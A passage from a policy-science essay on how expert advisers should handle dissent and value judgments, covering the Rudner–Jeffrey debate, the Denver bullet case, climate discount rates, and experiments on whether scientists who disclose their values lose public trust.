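Politicians who can replace the officials responsible for a report do not need to search it for a friendly dissent. The Ford School of Public Policy's *The unitary executive assault* presents a 2026 reply to Pamuk by the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos, who argues that an American president can now control almost the whole executive branch, including its science, by firing senior appointees who will not comply. Published dissents might make such a takeover harder to disguise, but only if someone who disagrees is left in place.

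### Speed and authority

Pamuk answers the worry that dissent slows urgent decisions by saying that urgency makes scrutiny more necessary. She argues that scientists in a new crisis have had no time to repeat studies or check each other's work, so their agreement is more likely to reflect a wish to look united. She also expects people to cooperate more readily with measures they have had a chance to challenge, though she cites no studies for either claim.

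The dates from 1976 suggest that a dissent need not take long. Sencer wrote his memo in about two days, Ford announced the programme eleven days later, and vaccination began more than six months after that. Alexander could have written his page of dissent over a weekend. It would not have delayed the manufacturers, because even a stockpiled vaccine has to be made first. When an official has to decide within hours, dissenters could give her a few sentences immediately and publish the full opinion later.

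The remaining objection is that visible disagreement weakens advisers' authority. Pamuk does cite experiments in response. Participants did not lose trust in findings when researchers reported uncertainty, especially when it was expressed in numbers. But a range around a figure differs from two experts contradicting each other, so the experiments support her only indirectly.

Hidden disagreement can damage authority too. On the evening of Ford's announcement, CBS News reported that some doctors and health officials opposed the programme but were afraid to say so in public. Its reporters had heard this from experts inside Sencer's agency. *Ford Announces* describes how the reporters concluded that the programme must be political, and some at CBS never trusted the programme again. If Alexander had published his reasons, the same doubts might have looked like an ordinary scientific disagreement.

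### When the advice is confidential

Pamuk's dissenters write for the public, so her proposal cannot apply unchanged to a body that advises in secret, for example on a weapons programme. Such a body can still attach a written dissent to its advice and send both to the decision maker. In 1976 a written dissent would have been enough to put Alexander's doubts in front of Ford. Writing a page before the meeting would also have taken less courage than accepting Ford's well-meant offer to talk privately. He made the offer at the end of a meeting that many of the scientists thought was for show, and anyone who accepted would have had to follow him out in front of colleagues who had just voted yes.

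Secrecy makes it easier for an official to pick the opinion she likes, because nobody outside knows there was another. The body could reduce this danger by publishing the vote without the reasons, which makes Moore's proposal more valuable here than in an open committee. It could also show the dissent to legislators with security clearance, or release it after a fixed number of years. Some dissents can be published without these precautions, because disagreements about value premises often contain no secrets. A member who would accept a longer delay for a smaller chance of disaster can explain that view publicly without revealing the length of the delay or the size of the chance.

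## Can evidence and values be separated in practice?

Advisers need to distinguish their value premises from the evidence, whether they want to leave those premises out to stay neutral or state them alongside a recommendation. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make this distinction even in principle. Several attempts to make it in real disputes give some idea of how well it works in practice.

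### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Before Richard Rudner, people who thought science involved value judgments usually pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human biases. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner called these arguments frail. An opponent could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps her biases out of her results. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would make value judgments. His argument has five steps:

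1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments in their role as scientists.

Richard Rudner took his examples from factory inspection. An inspector should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level. When no effect exists, a test at the 5% level will wrongly report one about one time in twenty. A scientist can reduce these false alarms by using the 1% level, but she will miss more real effects. Philosophers now call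 the problem of weighing such errors inductive risk.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first step. Suppose that tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Jeffrey pointed out that nobody can say whether it is probable enough without knowing whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. To use invented numbers, suppose the batch has a 99.9% probability of being safe, or odds of 999 to 1. Using it makes sense if a bad batch would do less than 999 times as much harm as a good batch does good. If that ratio is 100 for monkeys and 10,000 for children, the monkeys should get the vaccine and the children should not, although the evidence is the same. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decision to whoever has to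 act, though he did not regard this as a fully satisfactory account of science.

His point is useful to advisers because officials often base several decisions on one finding. In *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, Ashford (1988) says the central question is how much evidence should trigger regulation. He defines regulation to include warning people, controlling a hazard and compensating those it has harmed. An official might reasonably warn residents about a chemical on evidence too weak to justify closing the factory. If her advisers say only that the chemical is or is not harmful, they have applied the same standard of evidence to both decisions.

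Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. She could be wrong about that too, so she must again decide that her evidence is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that being 80% confident is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. Someone about to skate on a frozen lake can be 80% sure the ice will hold without any theory of probability. This reply seems right about private belief, but an adviser has to choose a figure, publish it and stop checking it, which is much closer to what Rudner meant by acceptance.

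The IPCC often makes two judgments of this kind in a single sentence. Dethier (2023) gives the example of high confidence that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. "Likely" is a probability, and "high confidence" expresses how much the IPCC trusts it. The IPCC does not say how much it trusts that confidence rating, so at some point it has judged the assessment good enough to publish.

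Rudner's answer is therefore logically sound, but the value judgment it identifies usually has much less effect than the one Jeffrey removed. In the invented figures for swine flu, vaccinating everyone was the better choice if the chance of a pandemic was above 10%. A committee that announced a coming pandemic would have made the president's decision for him. Choosing between reporting 2% and 3% would still take a judgment of Rudner's kind, but the president should do the same thing either way. The committee's view about which error is worse could settle the decision only near the 10% threshold, say if it had to choose between reporting 8% and 12%.

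### Values in the data and in the wording

Jeffrey's scientist needs data before she can assign a probability, and somebody has to classify them. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, discusses a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different cancer rates. A pathologist who calls a doubtful slide cancerous risks overstating the danger of dioxin and making regulation too strict, while calling it healthy risks the opposite. One of the later readings, which industry paid for, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

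Betz's hedging method would require advisers to carry the doubt about each slide through to the final estimate. Douglas replies that they often can't. For instance, epidemiologists take causes of death from death certificates. These are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to correct for it. Any estimate of the error could itself be wrong, so Rudner's problem arises again.

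The liver slides show that classification can affect regulation, but not that any pathologist let her values influence what she saw. Pathologists with identical values would probably still disagree about blurry tissue. For data this important, advisers can ask several pathologists who do not know the doses to read the slides, and publish every reading so that the official can see how much depends on the doubtful cases. But nobody will pay to do this for most data, so in practice advisers inherit thousands of small decisions that other people made and did not record.

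Advisers face a similar choice at the end of their work, when they put a conclusion into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. Such advisers often have to express their beliefs on a coarser, fixed scale. On the American intelligence agencies' scale, for example, "likely" stops at 80% and "very likely" starts there. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a dam failing is between 75% and 85%. Officials may do too little if she writes "likely", or evacuate a valley unnecessarily if she writes "very likely". The scale does not determine which word to use, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse, or follow a habit that favours one of them.

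The adviser could avoid most of this by adding the numbers. Steele's argument is therefore strongest where the format has no room for numbers, as with a colour-coded alert, or where the minister will hear only the one word.

### The bullet that Denver chose

Even an incomplete separation can settle a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets. It argued that a hollow-point bullet flattens on impact, so it is more likely to stop an armed person from firing back and less likely to pass through him or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts, and public hearings did not resolve the dispute. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the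 study of judgment and decision making*, politicians were making ballistics judgments they weren't qualified to make, while the ballistics experts were doing a poor job of making policy.

Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, split the question in two and described the result in *Science* in 1976. They asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do, without discussing any particular bullet. Three criteria emerged: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion. Hammond and Adelman gave the criteria equal weight, one third each, and combined the weights with the ratings:

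score = ⅓ × stopping effectiveness + ⅓ × avoidance of serious injury + ⅓ × safety of bystanders

The ratings below are invented to show how the method works. Higher numbers are better.

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoidance of serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Bullet A | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Bullet B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

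Bullet B scores highest when the criteria have equal weights. Bullet A scores higher than B if stopping effectiveness gets more than half the weight and the other two criteria split the rest equally. Bullet B beats the old bullet under any weights because it scores higher on every criterion.

The same was true of the real bullet that Hammond and Adelman recommended. Dhami and Mumpower quote their finding that it had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

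This was a very favourable case, because people with opposed values can agree to a change when the new option beats the existing one on every criterion. Few policy disputes contain such an option. The city also had only one decision to make, from a short list of products, and laboratories could test the consequences, which they cannot do for a climate policy. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes a federal project, begun in 1973, in which army ballistics researchers compared the commercially available cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people.

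Value judgments still got into the evidence. In November 1975, Paust, at the University of Houston's law school, sent the Colorado ACLU a new Justice Department report on stopping power and remarked that it "does not address wound injury" (*Letter from Paust to Town*, 1975). A city that relied on that report would have had good evidence about stopping power, which worried the police, but none about the wound injuries that worried their critics.

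The choice of criteria mattered too, because the effect of seemingly neutral equal weights depends on how many criteria are listed. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, which presumably means that bullets rated badly on one were rated badly on the other. If so, three equal weights gave harm about twice as much influence as stopping effectiveness. Somebody who listed only stopping and harm might have given each half the weight, and bullets A and B in the invented table would then tie.

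Officials may also not know their own weights. In 1955, Hammond described a way to infer such weights from a person's judgments. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A statistical model fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted that clinician's judgments of the other 39, with a median correlation of 0.85. An advisory body could similarly ask a minister to rate a few dozen imaginary options, then infer from her ratings how much weight she gave each consequence. She could then see her value premises and change any that surprised her.

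### The discount rate in climate economics

In Denver, everybody could agree that ballistics was a matter for experts and that the city should decide how much bystanders mattered. Climate economists have not been able to agree on which inputs experts should settle and which should be left to decision makers.

Most of the harm from today's emissions will come decades from now, while the cost of cutting them comes sooner. To compare the two, economists use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits. The usual formula is:

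r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Delta (δ) is the rate at which future welfare counts for less just because it is in the future. Eta (η) determines how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound counts half as much when it goes to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%:

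r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

The American economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of about 2%, this gives:

r = 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%

At Stern's rate, preventing £1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth about £249,000 today. At the higher rate it is worth about £4,700, less than a fiftieth as much. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, whereas Nordhaus favoured modest cuts that would deepen over the century. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, steep early cuts became the best policy there too, so their disagreement did not come mainly from climate science.

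The inputs can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Input | What evidence can show | What requires a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (g) | How fast consumption is likely to grow | Whether average consumption is a good enough measure of how well people live |
| Delta (δ) | The chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits | Whether welfare counts for less merely because it comes later |
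| Eta (η) | How people actually save and take risks | How much a gain to a rich person should count against a gain to a poor one |
| Market returns, as a check on r | What investors earn | Whether those returns should govern what the living owe to later generations |

Stern thought that a person's welfare matters equally whenever she is born, so his pure time discount rate of 0.1% a year allowed only for the chance of extinction. Given that value judgment, the rate was an estimate of the annual risk, and it implies a chance of roughly 10% over a century.

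Nordhaus instead chose δ and η so that the discount rate would match the returns people earn on investments, which he regarded as the more empirical approach. He had a good argument that if other investments earn 5.5% a year, a government that puts the money into climate projects earning 1.4% may leave future generations poorer than it could have. But people who will be alive in a hundred years have no part in today's markets, and using present-day savers' choices to set the rate for them is a value premise. An advisory body therefore cannot settle the matter by listing η only as evidence or only as a value, but it can state where it got the figure and that economists disagree about whether market behaviour is the right source.

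Changing Stern's inputs to the higher ones shows how much each contributes.

| Change to Stern's inputs | Discount rate | Value today of preventing £1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Growth of 2% | 2.1% | £125,000 |
| η of 2 | 2.7% | £70,000 |
| δ of 1.5% | 2.8% | £63,000 |
| All three | 5.5% | £4,700 |

The value judgments and the forecast also interact. Raising the growth forecast from 1.3% to 2% adds 0.7 points to the discount rate if η is 1, but 1.4 points if η is 2. An official who disagrees with the value judgment behind η therefore cannot correct the result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and needs someone to rerun the calculation with her figures.

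A vague statement of values would not help her either. The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's low δ but thought that an η of 1 gave too little weight to inequality. Because people in the future will probably be richer than people today, greater concern for the poor raises the discount rate. Raising η to 3 while keeping Stern's other figures gives a rate of 4%. An adviser who wrote only "We care about equality and about future generations" could defend almost any rate in the table.

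British officials mostly avoid the problem because the Treasury sets a standard discount rate of 3.5%, based on a δ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. Engineers who assess a flood barrier do not have to decide how much weight to give future generations, and critics know that the Treasury is responsible for that decision.

### Which values need separating?

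The sociologist Allan Mazur thought critics had made separating facts from values sound impossible by demanding too strict a separation. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter based on a 1979 article with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, he argues that only blatant value statements have to be kept apart from the facts. For example, how many cancers a nuclear plant will cause each year is a factual question, separate from the value question of how many to accept in return for its electricity. In his view, values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in with the evidence.

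Mazur tested this on a dispute over high-voltage power lines in upstate New York. Two of his co-authors, Marino and Becker, were the main scientific critics of the lines, and Mazur refereed between them and four experts who thought the lines safe. He asked for a list of disputed facts. In their first list, Marino and Becker asserted that electric and magnetic fields from the lines "can cause biological effects", which nobody could disprove. After the other side objected, they claimed instead that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from other people in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function, and they named measures such as blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to deny. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge, and the fourth did not comment.

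The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. The two sides had been fighting since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

Mazur had hoped to take the list to a "science court", a proposed panel of scientists that would rule on disputed facts and leave the policy to others. The referee had separated the facts from the policy fairly well, but the experts who thought the lines safe saw nothing to gain from letting anyone examine the facts, and they refused to take part. Some feared that a public debate would lend their critics credibility.

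The revised list also lacked a significance level, which Mazur said both sides should agree on in advance. He complains that a study can suggest that radiation causes cancer and still narrowly fail the usual 5% test. Moving the level to 10% would make it easier to find the lines harmful, and would shift the risk of error from the residents to the power company. The choice of level could therefore decide the dispute, even though it is not a blatant value statement. This makes Mazur's other condition the useful part of his proposal, that a value can stay mixed with the evidence if it is too slight to affect the decision.

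Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, doubts that more or better science can settle such disputes. He argues that nature is so complicated that each side can assemble sound facts to support the values it already holds, a problem he calls an "excess of objectivity". His most persuasive example is the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on the vote in Florida and which the Supreme Court eventually settled. The official margin was 537 votes, but counters had set aside more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote for president or more than one. Like the pathologists with their liver slides, the counters needed a rule for doubtful cases. A recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot.

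Scientists' training may incline them toward one side of a dispute. Sarewitz recounts how oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, while biologists feared that the noise would hurt whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as proof that they had been right to object. Both had read the report correctly, but they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Sarewitz suggests that a discipline can act like an inescapable conflict of interest. He does not claim that training causes scientists' values, and a few cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

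But evidence does restrict what each side can say. One of Sarewitz's examples of competing facts was a gap between surface thermometers, which showed clear warming, and satellites and weather balloons, which showed less. People who doubted global warming often cited it. In 2006 a US government review reported that researchers had found errors in the satellite and balloon data, and that the corrected records no longer showed a significant gap in the global average. The doubters lost a good argument, but the political fight over climate policy went on, as Sarewitz had predicted it would if scientists resolved the discrepancy.

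Sarewitz concludes that politics has to settle the values before science can help. The Denver case partly supports him, because the hearings made no progress until policymakers had said what a bullet should do. But officials should not settle everything in advance, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch's bioenergy example showed. They can name the consequences they care about at the start and decide how much weight to give each after seeing the estimates.

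### How far an advisory body can go

An advisory body can keep judgments about what matters separate from estimates of how each option will perform, as Hammond and Adelman did. The estimates will still contain some judgments about which error is worse, because some are built into data that other people produced. The body can test the judgments it knows about by varying them, for instance by using another reading of the slides or a higher η. It can then record which ones change the recommendation and, where it can calculate them, the values at which the change occurs.

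Five judgments with two reasonable settings each produce 32 combinations, so a busy committee will probably change one at a time and add up the effects. That method would understate the discount rate. Changing each of the three inputs alone adds 0.7, 1.3 and 1.4 points to Stern's 1.4%, which suggests a rate of 4.8%, but changing all three together gives 5.5%. Over a century, that difference roughly halves the value of preventing the damage, so a committee should at least test its two or three most important judgments in combination.

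## Does stating values cost advisers trust?

A committee that has identified its value assumptions must still decide whether to publish them. Du Bois thought people would stop believing researchers who seemed to have a cause, and John feared that disclosure would mislead anyone who expects science to be free of values. Elliott and Resnik thought disclosure was more likely to earn trust. Researchers have begun to test these predictions, mostly by showing people statements from fictional scientists.

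An adviser who brings up values may be doing several different things. Someone advising on the Thames Barrier discloses a value if she says that protecting homes matters more to her than saving public money. Her audience may or may not share that value. She recommends a policy if she says that London should build the higher barrier, and she takes a partisan side if she tells people to vote for the party that has promised it. Experiments often combine some of these, so disclosure itself may explain little of any loss of trust they find.

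### Dr Spence's last slide

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments with American adults. Participants saw the final slide of a talk about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastic bottles and food-can linings that may harm health. In one experiment, with 494 people, the fictional speaker, Dr Riley Spence, concluded either that BPA causes harm or that it does not. In the other, with 482 people, he recommended stricter or looser regulation. The slide named economic growth as a top national priority, named public health as one, or mentioned no value.

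Participants had already said which of the two they would put first. Afterwards they rated Spence on seven-point scales, including how far they trusted him to report all sides of the research to Congress. The table shows how much trust he gained or lost compared with when he stated no value. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Reader puts first | Spence puts first | His conclusion | Assessing the science | Recommending a policy |
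|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Growth | Fits his value | −1.01* | −0.74 |
| Growth | Growth | Goes against it | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Growth | Health | Fits his value | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Growth | Health | Goes against it | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| Health | Growth | Fits his value | −1.64* | −1.96* |
| Health | Growth | Goes against it | −0.67* | −0.92* |
| Health | Health | Fits his value | −0.92* | −0.06 |
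| Health | Health | Goes against it | −0.19 | −0.41 |

No group trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value. Trust fell most among readers who prioritized health when he said he put growth first and then found BPA harmless or recommended looser rules. Even when he shared their priority, these readers trusted him 0.92 points less if he then found BPA harmful, perhaps because they suspected he had reached the conclusion he wanted. The loss was close to zero when he recommended a policy instead, which suggests that people accept values in a recommendation more readily than in a finding.

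The groups were small, though, with 67 to 171 people in each. A drop of 0.74 points among 79 readers was not statistically significant, while a drop of 0.67 among 143 was, so which results reached significance depended partly on group size. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were younger, better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

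### A larger repeat of the experiment

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment in which Spence assesses the science. They showed the same slides to 988 Americans, about twice the original number, and gave them a standard questionnaire on trustworthiness. They also reanalysed the original data with their own method, which makes the results easier to compare. The differences below are again in points on a seven-point scale.

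| Finding | Original data | Replication | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers trust Spence more if he finds BPA harmful | 1.1 higher | 1.0 higher | Yes |
| Readers trust him less if he states a value | 0.52 lower | 0.12 lower, not significant | No |
| Readers trust him more if they share his value | 0.29 higher, not significant | 0.10 higher, not significant | No |
| Readers trust him more if he puts health first than if he puts growth first | 0.41 higher | 0.63 higher | Yes |

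Liberals were again likelier than conservatives to put health first. But only 48.3% of conservatives did so, whereas most had in the original sample.

The replication's results are consistent with anything from a 0.28-point loss in trust to a 0.04-point gain when a scientist states a value. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic had accustomed people to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. The new questionnaire and different pool of participants could also explain the difference from the original study.

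The small average probably combines two opposite effects. Spence scored 5.05 when he stated no value. The published figures imply that he scored about 4.6 when he put growth first and 5.3 when he put health first. Hicks and Lobato compared the two values with each other rather than with stating no value, so this is only suggestive, but readers seem to have cared more about which value he stated than about whether he stated one.

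The replication had 574 liberals and only 248 conservatives, which matters because trust in scientists now differs by party. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident that scientists act in the public interest, according to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*. Hicks and Lobato also did not repeat the experiment closest to the work of an advisory body, in which Spence recommends a policy. That experiment's results are still limited to 482 people and one chemical.

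### When the audience disagrees

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, chose abortion, on which most Americans already have a view, whereas few people have strong feelings about BPA. They showed 1,776 people a biography of an invented researcher who had written a best-selling book about abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or an engineering degree and much less experience. The biography described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or gave no view.

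Participants' trust in the medical researcher averaged 4.92 out of 7 when they did not know the researcher's view, and 4.01 when the researcher disagreed with them. Trust in the engineer averaged 3.98 when they did not know the engineer's view, and 5.05 when the engineer agreed with them. Agreement therefore raised trust in the engineer about as much as disagreement lowered trust in the medical researcher. If a researcher stated a view to an evenly divided audience, average trust would hardly change, but the two halves would end up about two points apart, which an experiment reporting only the average would not show.

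Taking a position on abortion goes well beyond stating a value premise, and Güngör and colleagues chose the topic to produce a large effect. But people may not realise or admit that they react this way. A separate group of 208 people, asked by the same researchers what matters in judging an expert, did not rate the expert's politics as highly relevant. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), in which most people in most countries said scientists should be more involved in policymaking.

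Advisers probably cannot solve the problem with a brief message. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) tested five ways of raising conservatives' trust in scientists in a study of 7,800 Americans. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* reports that the brief messages did not work.

### Recommending a policy

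Recommending a policy seems to harm scientists' credibility less than many of them fear. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist to a nationally representative sample of Americans. In five of six cases, advocacy did not harm the credibility of the scientist or of other climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, describe another experiment, in which climate scientists who suggested education campaigns were seen as more credible than those who only gave information. Those who called for regulation had no such advantage. An adviser's credibility therefore seems to depend more on what she recommends than on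 whether she recommends anything.

An adviser's wording also affects trust. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, ran experiments on three German disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves in residential areas. Participants read a news item in which a scientist gave advice for or against the measure. The scientist either claimed that the research proved the policy right or presented the policy as an option and admitted that one discipline covers only part of the problem. The more modest wording narrowed the gap in trust between people who liked the advice and people who did not, mainly by raising trust among those who disliked it most.

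This is the best evidence so far that advisers gain by separating their findings from their policy judgments. But the scientist in the modest version also sounded humbler, and that alone might have helped. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found in experiments that people trusted a scientist more when the scientist was described as intellectually humble. Every version of the German news items contained advice, so Post and Bienzeisler could not test whether giving no advice would have been better for the scientist.

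### Taking a side

In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) showed some Americans the endorsement and others an article about the journal's new design. As Post and Bienzeisler recount, Trump supporters who read the endorsement thought *Nature* less well informed on scientific issues, and more biased, than those who read about the design. The endorsement hardly raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal.

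Activism can also reduce a scientist's credibility, depending on its form. In an experiment with 491 Americans, Thürmer and colleagues compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. The second scientist also claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", which may explain part of this small gap.

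A second experiment, with 636 people, featured a scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block trains. Participants rated this scientist's findings 6.71 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 8.15 for those of a colleague who only taught and did research. They also trusted other scientists in the activist's field less. Advisory committees rarely protest in this way, but the loss of trust in other scientists gives them a reason to care what members do publicly in their own time.

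### Admitting uncertainty

Advisers face a similar worry that reporting their doubts will reduce trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had about 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

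Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence about uncertainty. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the figure barely changed with the range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the sentence. Although immigration is a contested subject in Britain, people who disliked it reacted to uncertainty about migration figures in much the same way as people who did not.

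The researchers then tested a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Giving a range for the unemployment rate did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) similarly found, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people, that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source. *Preregistration*, the plan for a large study of climate scientists, cites a 2026 review which found that admitting uncertainty raises trust on average, though results vary a lot with the context.

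Advisers who hedge should therefore give a range where they can. Wording like "We cannot rule out more", the last line of the invented dioxin statement, may reduce trust in them somewhat. For value premises, stating a switch point might similarly reassure readers more than a vague remark that the advice "depends on values", but that is a guess from experiments about unemployment and migration.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

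Hicks and Lobato distinguish trusting someone from judging that they deserve trust, and their questionnaire measured only how trustworthy Spence seemed. Stating a value does not change how a scientist did the work, so a lower rating does not mean the advice got worse.

Advisers can also get high ratings without deserving them. Spence gained about a point just by saying that BPA was harmful, although participants had no way of knowing whether he was right. An adviser who wanted high ratings could call every chemical dangerous.

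Some losses of trust are sensible. If a scientist puts economic growth first and then says an industrial chemical is safe, a reader who knows his priorities has reason to want a second opinion. It is also sensible to trust an estimate slightly less after seeing its range, while still trusting the statisticians who produced it. It is much harder to defend trusting an engineer over a medical researcher because the engineer shares your view on abortion.

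*Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) gives a medical example of the problem John raised. Patients who expect medicine to have no conflicts of interest may lose trust when doctors disclose ordinary ones. Doctors who said nothing would keep that trust, but it would depend on the patients' mistaken expectation.

### Ministers judging committees

The participants in all these experiments were ordinary citizens, and most of them were judging one scientist they had never heard of. A minister may have worked with her committee for years, and she has staff who can check its figures. She might welcome a statement of value premises because she can see what she can overrule, or dread it because the opposition will quote it. Readers may also judge a committee differently from an individual. *They never appear on TV* (2025) reports a survey in South Africa and Germany in which one respondent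 would trust a panel more, because a scientist can deceive the public but not other scientists. None of these experiments tested whether a panel keeps that trust when it states its values.

Spence's slide was also a poor example of disclosure. He named a national priority but did not say how it had affected his conclusion, or what he would have concluded with a different one. A record of value premises would include both. In the versions where he did not state his values, nobody found out about them later. Du Bois expected hidden motives to come out eventually, and advisers might then lose much more trust than if they had stated their motives at the start.

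A better study would use people who receive advice as part of their job. Researchers could give them a two-page committee report on a flood barrier in one of three versions: a bare recommendation, one with a general statement of values, or one with a full record and switch points. They could tell half the readers of each version that a single scientist wrote it. If ratings typically vary by about 1.3 points, the researchers would need about 300 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Britain has only 650 members of parliament, so most of the 900 participants would have to be local councillors and senior civil servants.

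Half the reports should contain a serious planted error, such as a damage estimate ten times too high. The researchers could then test whether the record helps officials tell sound advice from bad, as well as whether it makes them like the advisers more. Later they could reveal the hidden value premise to the officials who had read only the recommendation, and ask for a new rating. If officials with the full record caught more of the errors, a small drop in average trust would be worth accepting.

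## Who answers for the decision?

An official who trusts her advisers must still answer publicly for how she uses their advice. She is always formally accountable, because she signs the order and legislators can question her about it. But this accountability means little if she did not realise that the advice contained a value judgment, or if she did realise but told everyone that the experts had left her no choice. Advisers can help prevent the first failure by stating their value premises. Preventing the second depends on the official, who may want to share the blame.

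### The science charade

The second failure, the "science charade", takes its name from Wagner's (1995) *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*. Wagner argued that American agencies regulating toxic chemicals exaggerate how much science contributes to their standards to avoid accountability for the underlying policy choices.

An agency usually sets a standard in two steps. If a statute requires it to act when a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk", the agency first turns that phrase into a number, such as no more than one person in a million harmed. Agencies often make this choice openly. The agency then has to find the concentration that produces the chosen risk, which involves choices that are much harder to see. Experiments can establish how many nasal tumours high doses of formaldehyde cause in laboratory mice, but not what low doses do to people. The physicist Alvin Weinberg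 called such questions "trans-science", because people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. The agency has to fill the gap with an assumption, so the published standard depends on that assumption even though it looks like a measurement.

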